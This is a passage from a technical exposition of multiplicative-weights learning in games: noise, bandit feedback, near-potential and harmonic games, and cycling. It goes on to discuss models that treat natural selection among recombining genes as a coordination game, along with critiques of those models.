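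With learning rates of γ/t^β and β between 1/2 and 1, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks like exp(−aγt^(1−β)/(1 − β)), where a depends on the game. This is much slower than convergence without noise. If the rate is 0.1/t^0.6, the rates over the first 10,000 rounds sum to about 9.8, compared with 1,000 for a constant rate of 0.1. Larger rates always speed up the final approach to a strict equilibrium when there is no noise, but with noise, one large step in the wrong direction can move the players out of the basin permanently.

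### Seeing only one's own payoff

Players often have only bandit feedback, meaning they learn the payoff they received but not what their other actions would have given. Hedge still needs a payoff for every action, so each player estimates these payoffs. The estimate for the action just played is the payoff received divided by the probability of playing that action, and the estimate for every other action is 0.

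Suppose a High/Low player chooses High with probability 0.1 against a partner who always plays High. One time in ten, the player receives 1 and records an estimate of 10 for High; otherwise the estimate is 0. The estimates average 1, the correct value. If the player's probability of High were 0.001, the occasional nonzero estimate would be 1,000. The variance of the estimates grows without bound as the probability approaches zero.

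Cohen and colleagues therefore first require each player to choose an action uniformly at random with a fixed exploration probability, which keeps every action in use. Under this rule, play in a generic potential game converges with probability 1 to an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation improves as the exploration probability falls. The learning rate can be proportional to 1/n^β for any 0 < β ≤ 1.

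To reach an exact equilibrium, the exploration probability ε_n has to fall to zero along with the learning rate γ_n. For this case, they take β between 1/2 and 1 and impose three conditions:

- γ_n/ε_n² tends to 0.
- The sum of γ_n²/ε_n is finite.
- (ε_n − ε_(n+1))/γ_n² tends to 0.

As printed, the second and third conditions contradict each other. If ε_n = n^(−a), the second requires 2β > 1 + a and the third requires 2β < 1 + a, and the same conflict arises for every other decreasing schedule. The third condition may contain a misprint, with γ_n² where γ_n was intended. With γ_n, a schedule such as β = 0.8 and a = 0.3 meets all three conditions, although the proof would have to work with the weaker condition.

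### Sampled actions at a constant rate

*Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault, 2024) studies Hedge players who each keep their own constant learning rate. Every player draws an action from its current strategy, then sees the exact payoff each of its actions would have given against the others' draws, so the draws are the only source of noise. This noise vanishes at a pure profile, where each player keeps drawing the same action, so play can settle there even though the learning rates never fall.

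The dynamics settle at a strict equilibrium with positive probability. Suppose both High/Low players start with probability 0.9 on High and use η = 1. As long as both keep drawing High, each player's odds of playing Low rather than High fall by a factor of e every round. The probability that a player draws High in every round is the product of 1/(1 + e^(−t)/9) over t = 0, 1, 2, ..., which is about 0.84, so both players always draw High with probability about 0.71.

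D'Andrea and colleagues prove that, for any strict equilibrium in any finite game, with probability 1 either the players choose it in every round from some point on, or the probability that they choose it in the next round tends to 0. It follows that the probability of playing some strict equilibrium in the next round tends to 0 or 1.

Both limits can occur even when the players share a payoff, as in one of their examples:

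| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Top-Left and Bottom-Middle are strict equilibria. But if the column player settles on Right, both rows pay the row player the same, so the row player's strategy stops changing. If the row player then plays Top with probability between 1/3 and 2/3, Left and Middle are each worth less than 2 on average, and the column player may never return to them. With positive probability, the players get 2 forever instead of 3.

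With a constant rate, sampling also restricts which mixed equilibria can be limits. Suppose a player's strategy converges to a mixture of two actions. The other players keep drawing every combination of actions they use. If the player's two actions pay differently against one of these combinations, the odds between them change by the same factor each time it is drawn, so the strategy cannot converge. At a limit, all the actions a player uses must therefore pay the same against every combination the others might draw. D'Andrea and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium with equalizing payoffs. Their paper equates it with Kleinberg and colleagues' weak stability, which is correct for two players, but with three or more, equalizing payoffs is a stricter condition. In the game where three players each choose +1 or −1 and receive the product, even mixing is weakly stable, but once the other two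 have drawn their actions, one choice pays 1 and the other −1. Sampled play therefore cannot converge to even mixing.

In what D'Andrea and colleagues call strong coordination games, such as High/Low, all players have the same list of actions, and each receives a positive payoff if they all match and 0 otherwise. With probability 1, the players eventually match on one action and keep playing it, whatever their constant rates and positive starting probabilities.

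Proving this for three or more players requires showing that the probability of a match cannot tend to zero. Let M be the probability that everyone chooses the action k on which a match is currently most likely. When M is very small, draws in which all players but one choose k are far more common than full matches. After such a draw, the remaining player raises its probability of choosing k. This effect outweighs all the others, so the expected value of 1/M doesn't rise, which prevents 1/M from tending to infinity.

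Under sampling, U can fall on average even at tiny learning rates, which rules out the natural proof of convergence by showing that U rises on average. D'Andrea and colleagues show this in a game that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose player 1 hardly learns at all and plays the first action with probability 0.4875, while player 2 plays it with probability 0.25 and learns at η = 0.18. Player 2 should play the first action less often, because player 1 plays the second slightly more often. But Hedge moves player 2's log-odds up or down at random, and below 1/2 the probability is a convex function of the log-odds, so random moves raise it on average. This effect outweighs the downward push from player 1's play, and the expected payoff falls by about 0.00002 in the round.

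Sampling noise can also change the outcome. Without noise, if both players in this game start with probability 0.4 on the first action, they always end up matching on the second. In D'Andrea and colleagues' simulations, 18% of 500 runs from this start ended with a match on the first action. They checked that sampled play converges in every common-payoff game with two players and two actions each, but leave larger games open.

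### Players whose payoffs differ

Lasting differences between the players' payoffs do not average out. Suppose player i receives u plus its own term, which depends on the combination played and is at most δ in absolute value. Each player runs Hedge on its own payoffs, and U is still the expected value of the common part u.

Let r_i be the total probability that player i shifts between actions in a round. As shown in the section on Hedge, this shift raises the player's own expected payoff by at least 4r_i²/η if the others stand still. The player's private term can account for at most 2δr_i of this rise, so the common value U rises by at least 4r_i²/η − 2δr_i. With two players, the cross term lowers U by at most S(r_1² + r_2²), where S is the range of u. If η is at most 2/S, then

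U(x′) − U(x) ≥ (2/η) · [r_1(r_1 − ηδ) + r_2(r_2 − ηδ)].

U therefore rises whenever either player shifts more than about 1.21ηδ, and otherwise it can fall by at most ηδ² in a round. In High/Low with η = 1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.061 and U never falls by more than 0.0025 in a round.

This doesn't prove that the players settle. If u is constant and the private terms form a game of Matching Pennies with stakes of δ, U never changes and the players' strategies cycle forever in steps smaller than ηδ. The cycling does little harm, because no player could ever gain more than 2δ by switching strategy.

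The inequality also does not prove that the players get close to an equilibrium, because a small step under Hedge does not imply a small incentive to move, as the long waits in the spiral game show. U can also lose up to ηδ² a round during such a wait, and the inequality does not limit the total loss.

Projected gradient ascent doesn't have this problem, because a small step under that rule implies a nearly optimal strategy. Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) use mirror descent with a suitable smooth penalty, a family that includes this rule. Their Theorem 4.10 covers games in which the players' gains from deviating differ by at most δ from those in some potential game. The potential rises as long as the current profile is not a Nash equilibrium to within a multiple of √δ.

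For projected gradient ascent, the calculation above improves the bound from order √δ to order δ. The rise in a player's own payoff is again proportional to the square of the step divided by η, and the private term's effect is proportional to δ times the step. Once the potential stops rising, every step is therefore at most of order ηδ, and a player whose step is that small can gain at most order δ by deviating. With δ = 0.0001, the two bounds are 0.01 and 0.0001 before constants. The order δ is the best possible, since the alteration itself can let a player gain that much by leaving an exact equilibrium.

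### Which equilibria survive in High/Low

If each payoff changes by at most δ, the gain from any deviation changes by at most 2δ. A strict equilibrium at which every deviation loses at least g therefore stays strict if δ is below g/2. In High/Low, a player who leaves High-High loses 1 and one who leaves Low-Low loses 1/2, so High-High stays strict if δ is below 1/2, and Low-Low if δ is below 1/4.

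Let α_i be player i's gain from matching when the partner plays High, and β_i its gain from matching when the partner plays Low. Originally these are 1 and 1/2 for both players, and an alteration can move each by up to 2δ. While both are positive, player i prefers High when the partner's probability of High is above the threshold β_i/(α_i + β_i), which was originally 1/3. The threshold can move by up to 4δ/3 in either direction. At δ = 1/4 it can reach 0, so Low-Low can stop being a strict equilibrium. At δ = 1/2 it can reach 1, so High-High can stop being strict too.

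As long as both players still want to match, the altered game is a weighted potential game. Player i's advantage from playing High is D_i times the partner's distance above the threshold, where D_i = α_i + β_i is player i's stake. Both players therefore respond to the same potential, the product of their distances from the thresholds, at rates scaled by their stakes. The linear update raises this potential at any admissible learning rate, and Hedge raises it whenever η√(D_1D_2) < 8, so the players still converge even though their payoffs differ.

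The boundary between the basins moves with the thresholds. Let x and y be the players' probabilities of High. Write x\* for the value of x at which player 2 is indifferent and y\* for the value of y at which player 1 is. The method used for the original game gives the continuous-time boundary as the set of points where

D_2 · KL(x\* ‖ x) = D_1 · KL(y\* ‖ y),

with the players on opposite sides of the two thresholds. Here KL compares the two-action distributions that give High these probabilities. If the left side is larger, player 1 pulls player 2 across, and if the right side is larger, the reverse happens. The partner's stake multiplies each player's distance because a player with more at stake moves faster, and so gives way sooner.

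Small changes to the payoffs move the boundary a long way. With δ = 0.1, the thresholds can lie anywhere between 0.20 and 0.47. In the original game, 26% of uniformly random starts end at Low-Low. This share falls to 11% if both thresholds are 0.20 and rises to 45% if both are 0.47. Both equilibria remain strict in either case, so a test of strictness alone would not reveal the change.

### Near-potential games

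*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) studies payoff alterations in general. It measures the distance between two games by their maximum pairwise difference, which is the largest difference between the games in what any player gains from any single deviation. The potential game closest to a given game can be found by solving a convex optimisation problem.

In a game with two players and two actions each, the distance to the nearest potential game can be found by going once around the four cells of the table and adding up the gains of the player who moves at each step. The distance is a quarter of the absolute value of this sum. In a potential game the sum is zero, because it is the total change in Φ on a path that returns to its start. For an altered High/Low game, the distance is |D_1 − D_2|/4.

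Their results concern rules other than multiplicative weights. In a game at distance δ from a potential game with h combinations of actions, they prove:

- **Better replies:** If players switch one at a time to better replies, play ends up among pure profiles from which no player can gain more than δh.
- **Fictitious play:** If the game has finitely many equilibria and δ is small enough, the frequencies of past play converge to a small neighbourhood of the equilibria.
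- **Logit response:** If players revise one at a time and mostly choose best replies, with a temperature τ that sets how often they choose others, the long-run probability of each combination differs by at most tanh(δ(h − 1)/τ) from its softmax value in the nearby potential game.

These bounds weaken quickly as games grow. With twenty players and two actions each, h is more than a million, so even a distance of one millionth allows a gain of more than 1. The logit bound is also loose for small games. With h = 4, δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, it allows an error of up to 0.29 in each probability.

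In games far from any potential game, long-run behavior need not even vary continuously with the payoffs. In one of their examples, changing a single payoff from θ to −θ, however small θ is, turns convergence to a pure equilibrium into an endless cycle of better replies, because only the weak incentive θ kept play from cycling. The gains around the four cells of the original game add up to 4 − θ, so its distance from the nearest potential game is about 1, roughly half its largest payoff.

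### When cycling returns

Candogan and colleagues showed how to split any finite game into a potential game and a harmonic game. Legacci and colleagues later described the split, which is unique up to strategic equivalence. A game is harmonic if, at every combination of actions, the gains from all players' possible single deviations add up to zero, as in Matching Pennies. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) contrasts the two parts under the replicator dynamics, where a potential game has a function that rises over time and a harmonic game has one that stays constant.

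Legacci and colleagues prove that in harmonic games, almost every run of the replicator dynamics returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) extends this result to the continuous-time version of every FTRL rule and to a broader definition of harmonic games, in which deviations can carry different weights. The players' regret stays bounded even though their strategies never converge.

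In discrete time, the harmonic part of a game pushes players away from mixed equilibria. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that plain FTRL, including Hedge, moves away from these equilibria at a geometric rate in harmonic games where players affect one another only in pairs. Optimistic FTRL converges to an equilibrium in harmonic games at a geometric rate, under a mild condition on the game. But in coordination games, optimism makes Hedge more sensitive to its starting point, so a player who doesn't know which part of the game dominates cannot tell whether to use optimism.

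In a game with a coordination part and a harmonic part, the size of the harmonic part does not by itself determine whether play cycles. In one example, two players each choose A, B or C. The harmonic part is rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The winner gains λ, the loser loses λ and a tie gives both players zero. The example adds this harmonic part to two different coordination games.

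The game adds λ times rock-paper-scissors to a three-action coordination game in which both players receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. At a match, each player receives 1 and could get λ by switching to the winning action. All three matches therefore remain strict equilibria, and attract nearby starts, as long as λ is below 1. Above 1, the only equilibrium is for both players to mix evenly. Deviations from it grow at a rate of 1/3 in some directions whatever λ is, because the rock-paper-scissors part adds only a rotation. A run that starts with positive probability on every action can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, so for λ > 1 almost no run converges.

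In the second game, both players receive 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they match. Cycling returns for any λ above 0. Suppose player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B, so that player 1 wins. Player 2 can switch to C, which beats A, and gain 2λ without causing a match. Player 1 then gains by switching to B, player 2 by switching to A, and so on through all six mismatches. When λ is below 1, no other switch from these six profiles raises the switching player's payoff. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that a cycle of this kind, which no player can gain by leaving, is always stable under the replicator dynamics.

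The two games respond differently because the matches in the first are strict equilibria, while the mismatches in the second are not. A player at a mismatch can switch to the third action without losing anything, so even the smallest private incentive determines which action the player chooses. At λ = 1, the second game is a rescaled version of the one Lloyd Shapley used in 1964 to show that fictitious play can fail to converge. Multiplicative weights approaches the same six-step cycle in this game.

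Players can earn more by cycling than at equilibrium. On the cycle in the second game, they almost never match, so together they earn about 2 per round. When both mix evenly, they match a third of the time and together earn 4/3. The 2026 paper on limit cycles also finds that, in a game due to Jordan, payoffs can be much higher on the cycle than at the equilibrium.

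## Natural selection among recombining genes as a coordination game

Biologists have long struggled to explain why sexual reproduction is so common. It takes time and energy, each parent passes on only half of its genes, and it breaks up combinations of genes that work well together. To study this puzzle, Chastain and colleagues modeled natural selection under sex as a coordination game. The players are genes, and a gene's actions are its alleles. Its mixed strategy is the list of those alleles' frequencies in the population. All the genes share one payoff, which is the fitness of the organism carrying them, meaning its expected number of offspring.

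In their model the organisms are haploid, meaning they carry one copy of each gene. The population is infinite and mates at random, and each generation replaces the one before. With two genes, a genotype is a pair of alleles (i, j) with frequency p_ij and fitness w_ij = 1 + sΔ_ij, where s is the selection strength and each Δ_ij lies between −1 and 1. Under weak selection, s is very small, so all genotypes are nearly equally fit.

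### One generation as one round

Write x_i for the frequency of allele i of the first gene and y_j for that of allele j of the second. Suppose that the alleles are independent, so that p_ij = x_i · y_j. Genotypes leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, so after selection the frequency of (i, j) is x_i · y_j · w_ij / w̄, where w̄ is the average fitness. Mating then reshuffles alleles among the offspring, but it does not change how common each allele is. To find the new frequency of allele i, sum over its partners:

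x_i′ = (x_i / w̄) · Σ_j y_j (1 + sΔ_ij) = x_i · (1 + s·m_i) / (1 + s·Δ̄), with m_i = Σ_j y_jΔ_ij,

where Δ̄ is the average of Δ over the population. This is the linear update with payoffs Δ and learning rate ε = s, which is Theorem 3 of Chastain and colleagues. The distribution x_i · y_j · w_ij / w̄ is also the reweighted distribution y from the ascent proof. A population contains it as the genotype frequencies after selection.

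The number m_i is the allele's mixability, or action value, measured on the scale of Δ. It depends on the current partners, so an allele can mix well in one population and badly in another.

The High/Low game becomes a genetic example if High-High organisms have fitness 1.01, Low-Low organisms 1.005 and all other organisms 1, so that s = 0.01. When both High alleles have frequency 0.40, High has mixability 0.40 and Low has 0.30, and one generation raises High from 0.4000 to 0.4002. High needs nearly 800 generations to pass 0.96, compared with twelve rounds when ε = 1.

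Without sex, each offspring copies one parent, so selection acts on whole genotypes and the fittest one present takes over. Suppose both High alleles start at a frequency of 0.30 and are paired independently, so that 9% of the organisms are High-High and 49% are Low-Low. In an asexual population, High-High overtakes Low-Low after about 340 generations and eventually replaces all other genotypes. In a sexual population under the linear update, High is paired with Low too often and the population ends at Low-Low, losing half of the available fitness advantage. Sex here favors alleles that do well with many partners over good combinations. Chastain and colleagues regard this as the central feature of sex, whereas earlier theories tried to explain it away as a defect.

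### The Wright manifold and Nagylaki's theorem

The derivation assumed independent alleles. Geneticists call the set of populations with independent alleles the Wright manifold, and the gap D_ij = p_ij − x_i · y_j linkage disequilibrium. Selection pushes a population off the manifold. In the example with both High alleles at 0.40, one round of selection makes 16.11% of the organisms High-High, while independence would give 16.02%. The alleles would stay independent only if each genotype's fitness were a product of one number per allele, and then the genes would not interact.

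Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, moves the population back toward linkage equilibrium. The recombination rate r is at most 1/2, which is its value for genes on different chromosomes, and is close to 0 for neighbouring genes on the same chromosome. Without selection, recombination multiplies every D_ij by 1 − r in each generation. Selection adds new disequilibrium of order s, so the two effects balance when D is of order s/r.

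Nagylaki's theorem justifies the model on the basis of this balance. As Chastain and colleagues state it, linkage disequilibrium is of order s after 3 log(1/s) generations, or about 14 when s = 0.01. From then on, some process on the Wright manifold stays within order s of the true genotype frequencies. Both this process and the true frequencies converge, and their equilibria correspond one to one.

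The theorem guarantees that such a process exists but, as Meir and Parkes point out, does not establish that it is the linear update started from the population's own allele frequencies. They also note that the theorem requires selection to be weak relative to recombination, a condition that the game-theoretic account omits.

The word "precisely" in Theorem 3 depends on a different assumption. Chastain and colleagues let each offspring draw each gene from either parent with equal probability. Half of the offspring then inherit both alleles from the same parent and keep that parent's combination. Their equation for the next generation omits these offspring, which amounts to setting r = 1. Allele frequencies would then follow the linear update exactly in every generation, but r cannot exceed 1/2 in real organisms. At r = 1/2, half of the disequilibrium remains after each generation, so the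 population is no longer on the manifold when the theorem is applied a second time.

### Allele frequencies without independence

Meir and Parkes, who first presented their paper at a conference in 2015, removed both the independence assumption and weak selection. Their main result has a short explanation. Recombination moves alleles between genomes without creating or destroying any, so only selection changes allele frequencies. Selection multiplies the number of copies of an allele by the average fitness of the organisms that carry it. Therefore

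x_i′ = x_i · f_i / w̄, with f_i = Σ_j P(j | i) · w_ij,

where P(j | i) is the frequency of partner j among carriers of allele i. The formula holds for any fitness table, recombination rate, starting population and number of genes. It has the form of the parameter-free linear update, but an action's value is now its average payoff in the combinations in which it actually occurs. Under independence P(j | i) equals y_j, and the formula reduces to the one above.

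If recombination comes before selection, f_i is replaced by a weighted average, with weight r on the average over independent partners and weight 1 − r on the average over actual partners. Meir and Parkes give an example in which the two orders lead to different allele frequencies after two generations, 0.602 and 0.598. The second figure is a mistake, because it is the result with no recombination in the second generation. If a population starts with independent alleles, both orders give the same allele frequencies in every generation, because the first recombination changes nothing and a final recombination never affects allele frequencies.

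Their result is more general, but the ascent and convergence proofs for the linear update do not carry over to it. In the original model, allele frequencies alone determine the next generation. Here f_i also depends on which alleles occur together, and that depends on r and on the population's history. Average fitness can fall. For example, if half of the organisms in the High/Low example are High-High and half are Low-Low, average fitness is 1.0075. After one generation with r = 1/2, a quarter of the organisms carry mismatched alleles and average fitness is 1.0056.

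Meir and Parkes use the same fitness table to show that correlation can also change where the population ends up. Both High alleles start at 0.32, just below the boundary of 1/3. The population goes to Low-Low under the linear update, but to High-High under the true dynamics with r = 0.05.

Selection favours matched genotypes, so High alleles become paired with other High alleles more often than by chance. For about the first twenty generations, the frequency of High falls slightly, from 0.3200 to 0.3196. By then the disequilibrium has grown enough to make carriers of High fitter on average than carriers of Low, and High then rises. At this recombination rate, the boundary for slowly changing populations is near 0.311. With r = 1/2 it would be near 0.332, so the linear update is a good approximation when selection is much weaker than recombination. Meir and Parkes think a general error bound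 in terms of s/r plausibly exists, but say it would need its own careful proof.

Weak selection alone does not keep a population near the Wright manifold. Suppose one genotype out of four has fitness 1 + s, the others have fitness 1, all start equally common and there is no recombination. The fittest genotype's share rises toward 1, and when it reaches 5/8, every genotype frequency is 1/16 away from its value under independence. This happens after about 160 generations if s = 0.01 and about 1,600 if s = 0.001, so a smaller s delays the departure from the manifold but does not reduce its size.

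### How many alleles could coexist

If sex promotes alleles that work well with many partners, it might also preserve genetic diversity. Chastain and colleagues tested this by checking whether equilibria with many surviving alleles exist when the entries of Δ are drawn independently from continuous distributions symmetric about zero.

Let B be the k×k part of the table for k alleles of each gene. These alleles can coexist if there are positive frequencies x and y at which all of a gene's alleles have the same mixability c, so that every entry of By and of Bᵀx equals c. If the two genes keep different numbers of alleles, such frequencies exist with probability zero. Chastain and colleagues also require c to be positive, since otherwise the population shrinks to extinction. Solving for x and y shows that these conditions hold exactly when every row and every column of the inverse of B has a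 positive sum.

If the 2k signs were independent, the probability of this would be 2^(−2k). The proof shows it is at least twice that. Reversing all the signs in a row or column of B produces an equally likely table and also reverses one row or column of the inverse. Combining such reversals gives 2^(2k−1) different tables, because reversing all the rows and all the columns restores the original.

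Starting from any B, we can repeatedly flip the signs in a row or column of the inverse whose sum is negative. Each flip raises the total of all the entries, and there are finitely many tables, so the process ends, and it can end only when no row or column sum is negative. At least one of the 2^(2k−1) equally likely tables therefore meets the condition, so the probability is at least 2^(−2k+1). For k = 2 the bound is 1/8 and the exact probability is 1/6.

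The probability is small, but there are many possible sets of alleles. If each gene has 20 alleles, there are 15,504 ways to choose five of them, and about 240 million pairs of choices. Each pair supports an equilibrium with probability at least 1/512, so the expected number of such equilibria is at least about 470,000. Chastain and colleagues concluded that "genetic diversity does not suffer much at equilibrium."

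### Whether populations reach them

That conclusion does not follow from the count, because an equilibrium can exist without any typical population approaching it. Mehta and colleagues compare the mixed equilibria to a coin standing on its edge, which is possible in theory but is not how a tossed coin lands. With probability one, a random fitness table repeats no number in any row or column, so by their theorem for the linear update, almost every starting population ends at a pure equilibrium, with a single surviving allele of each gene. A random 20×20 table has on average only about ten pure equilibria (400/39).

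Many of the 470,000 equilibria are fixed points but not Nash equilibria, because some allele outside the chosen five would do better. A population that starts with all 20 alleles of each gene cannot converge to such a point.

The 2014 version of the argument, *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, offers a different reason to expect diversity. Its abstract describes the multiplicative update as maximising a trade-off between cumulative performance and entropy, which it presents as a new view of how diversity is maintained. In symbols, each gene's allele frequencies at generation t approximately maximise

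Σ_i x_i · M_i − (1/s) · Σ_i x_i log x_i,

where M_i is the sum of allele i's mixabilities so far. This is the description of Hedge as a member of the FTRL family, and it holds for the linear update when s is small. The second term is the entropy divided by s, so weaker selection puts more weight on keeping the frequencies even.

However, the entropy term never exceeds (log m)/s for a gene with m alleles, while differences between the sums M_i can grow without limit. If one of two equally common alleles keeps a mixability advantage of 0.1 at s = 0.01, it becomes more than 1,000 times as common as the other after about 7,000 generations. The entropy term determines how long this takes but cannot prevent it. Meir and Parkes accept the formula as technically correct but object that once only one allele per gene remains, the entropy is zero and plays no part in what selection maximises. They note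 that Chastain and colleagues, who wrote the 2014 paper, disagree with their conclusions.

Diversity can still last a long time. In the High/Low example with s = 0.01, suppose both High alleles start one percentage point above the mixed equilibrium. They need roughly 700 generations to get ten points above it. In 2012 Chastain and colleagues remarked that actual evolution never stabilises, since new mutations keep adding alleles, so the slow loss of alleles matters more than the final state. This argument supports a weaker claim than the one about equilibria, because mutation supplies the diversity and selection only removes it slowly. Mehta and colleagues assign mutation and selection the same roles and conclude that haploid populations need mutation or the formation of new species to stay diverse.

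Most biologists had expected selection to eliminate genetic diversity in haploids. Barton, Novak and Paixão noted this in a commentary published alongside the 2014 paper, adding that there seemed to be no formal proof. Novak and Barton later proved in *When does frequency-independent selection maintain genetic variation?* that constant selection eliminates variation in a well-mixed haploid population, however the genes interact, provided that alleles are independent.

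Without independence the question is harder. Pontz and Feldman say that results for haploids are scarce and almost always depend on extra assumptions, and they use game theory to derive a condition on the fitness values. Meir and Parkes point to two-gene examples from the early 1980s in which a population cycles forever under fixed fitness values, so even convergence can fail when selection is strong.

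Such failures seem to be rare. When Meir and Parkes simulated 1,000 random fitness tables with eight alleles of one gene and five of the other, the population nearly always converged to a single genotype, and converged faster under stronger selection. Most runs did not end at the fittest genotype, and the quality of the outcome was about the same at every selection strength.

*Game changing mutation* also criticises the original work for not showing that the dynamics converge or that fitness steadily increases. For the linear update, the Baum–Eagon inequality and the theorem of Losert and Akin together prove both. According to the same critique, the original model implies that a converging population reaches maximal fitness. However, the population may reach only a local maximum, as in the Low-Low outcome.

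### What the model leaves out

Diploid organisms, including humans, carry two copies of each gene, and this can reverse the conclusion about diversity. Both copies come from the same pool of alleles, so they act like two players who must always use the same mixed strategy. Average fitness is then quadratic in a single gene's frequencies, and the trace argument for the instability of mixed equilibria no longer applies. If organisms with two different alleles of a gene are fitter than those with two identical ones, both alleles persist. Similarly, in the two-bin game, players who both use the linear update and start with the same probability converge to an even mixture.

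The model also has no mutation. Chastain and colleagues note that a player can take up an unused action when it becomes profitable, whereas an extinct allele does not come back. A population can therefore settle in a state where an allele it lacks would do better. In this model, that can happen only with alleles missing from the start.

Fitness values are also fixed and do not depend on the environment or on how common a genotype is. The 2012 corollary about noise allows fitness to vary randomly around fixed averages, but its proof fails. According to Novak and Barton, it is unclear whether selection that fluctuates over time can maintain variation without some further mechanism.

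The assumption of an infinite population fits awkwardly with weak selection. Chastain and colleagues justify weak selection by Kimura's neutral theory, which attributes most evolutionary change to chance sampling in finite populations, but an infinite population has no such sampling. If the High/Low example instead had 10,000 organisms, with both High alleles at 0.40, chance would typically move each frequency by about 0.005 in one generation, twenty times as much as selection does.

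The random changes partly cancel while those from selection add up, but selection needs about 400 generations to match the effect of chance. By then chance has typically moved the frequencies by about 0.1, enough to carry them below 1/3 and into the basin of Low-Low. Finite populations are also central to a different link between sex and regret, proposed by Edhan, Hellman and Sherill-Rofe in 2017. According to Meir and Parkes, the advantage of sex in that model comes from better sampling.
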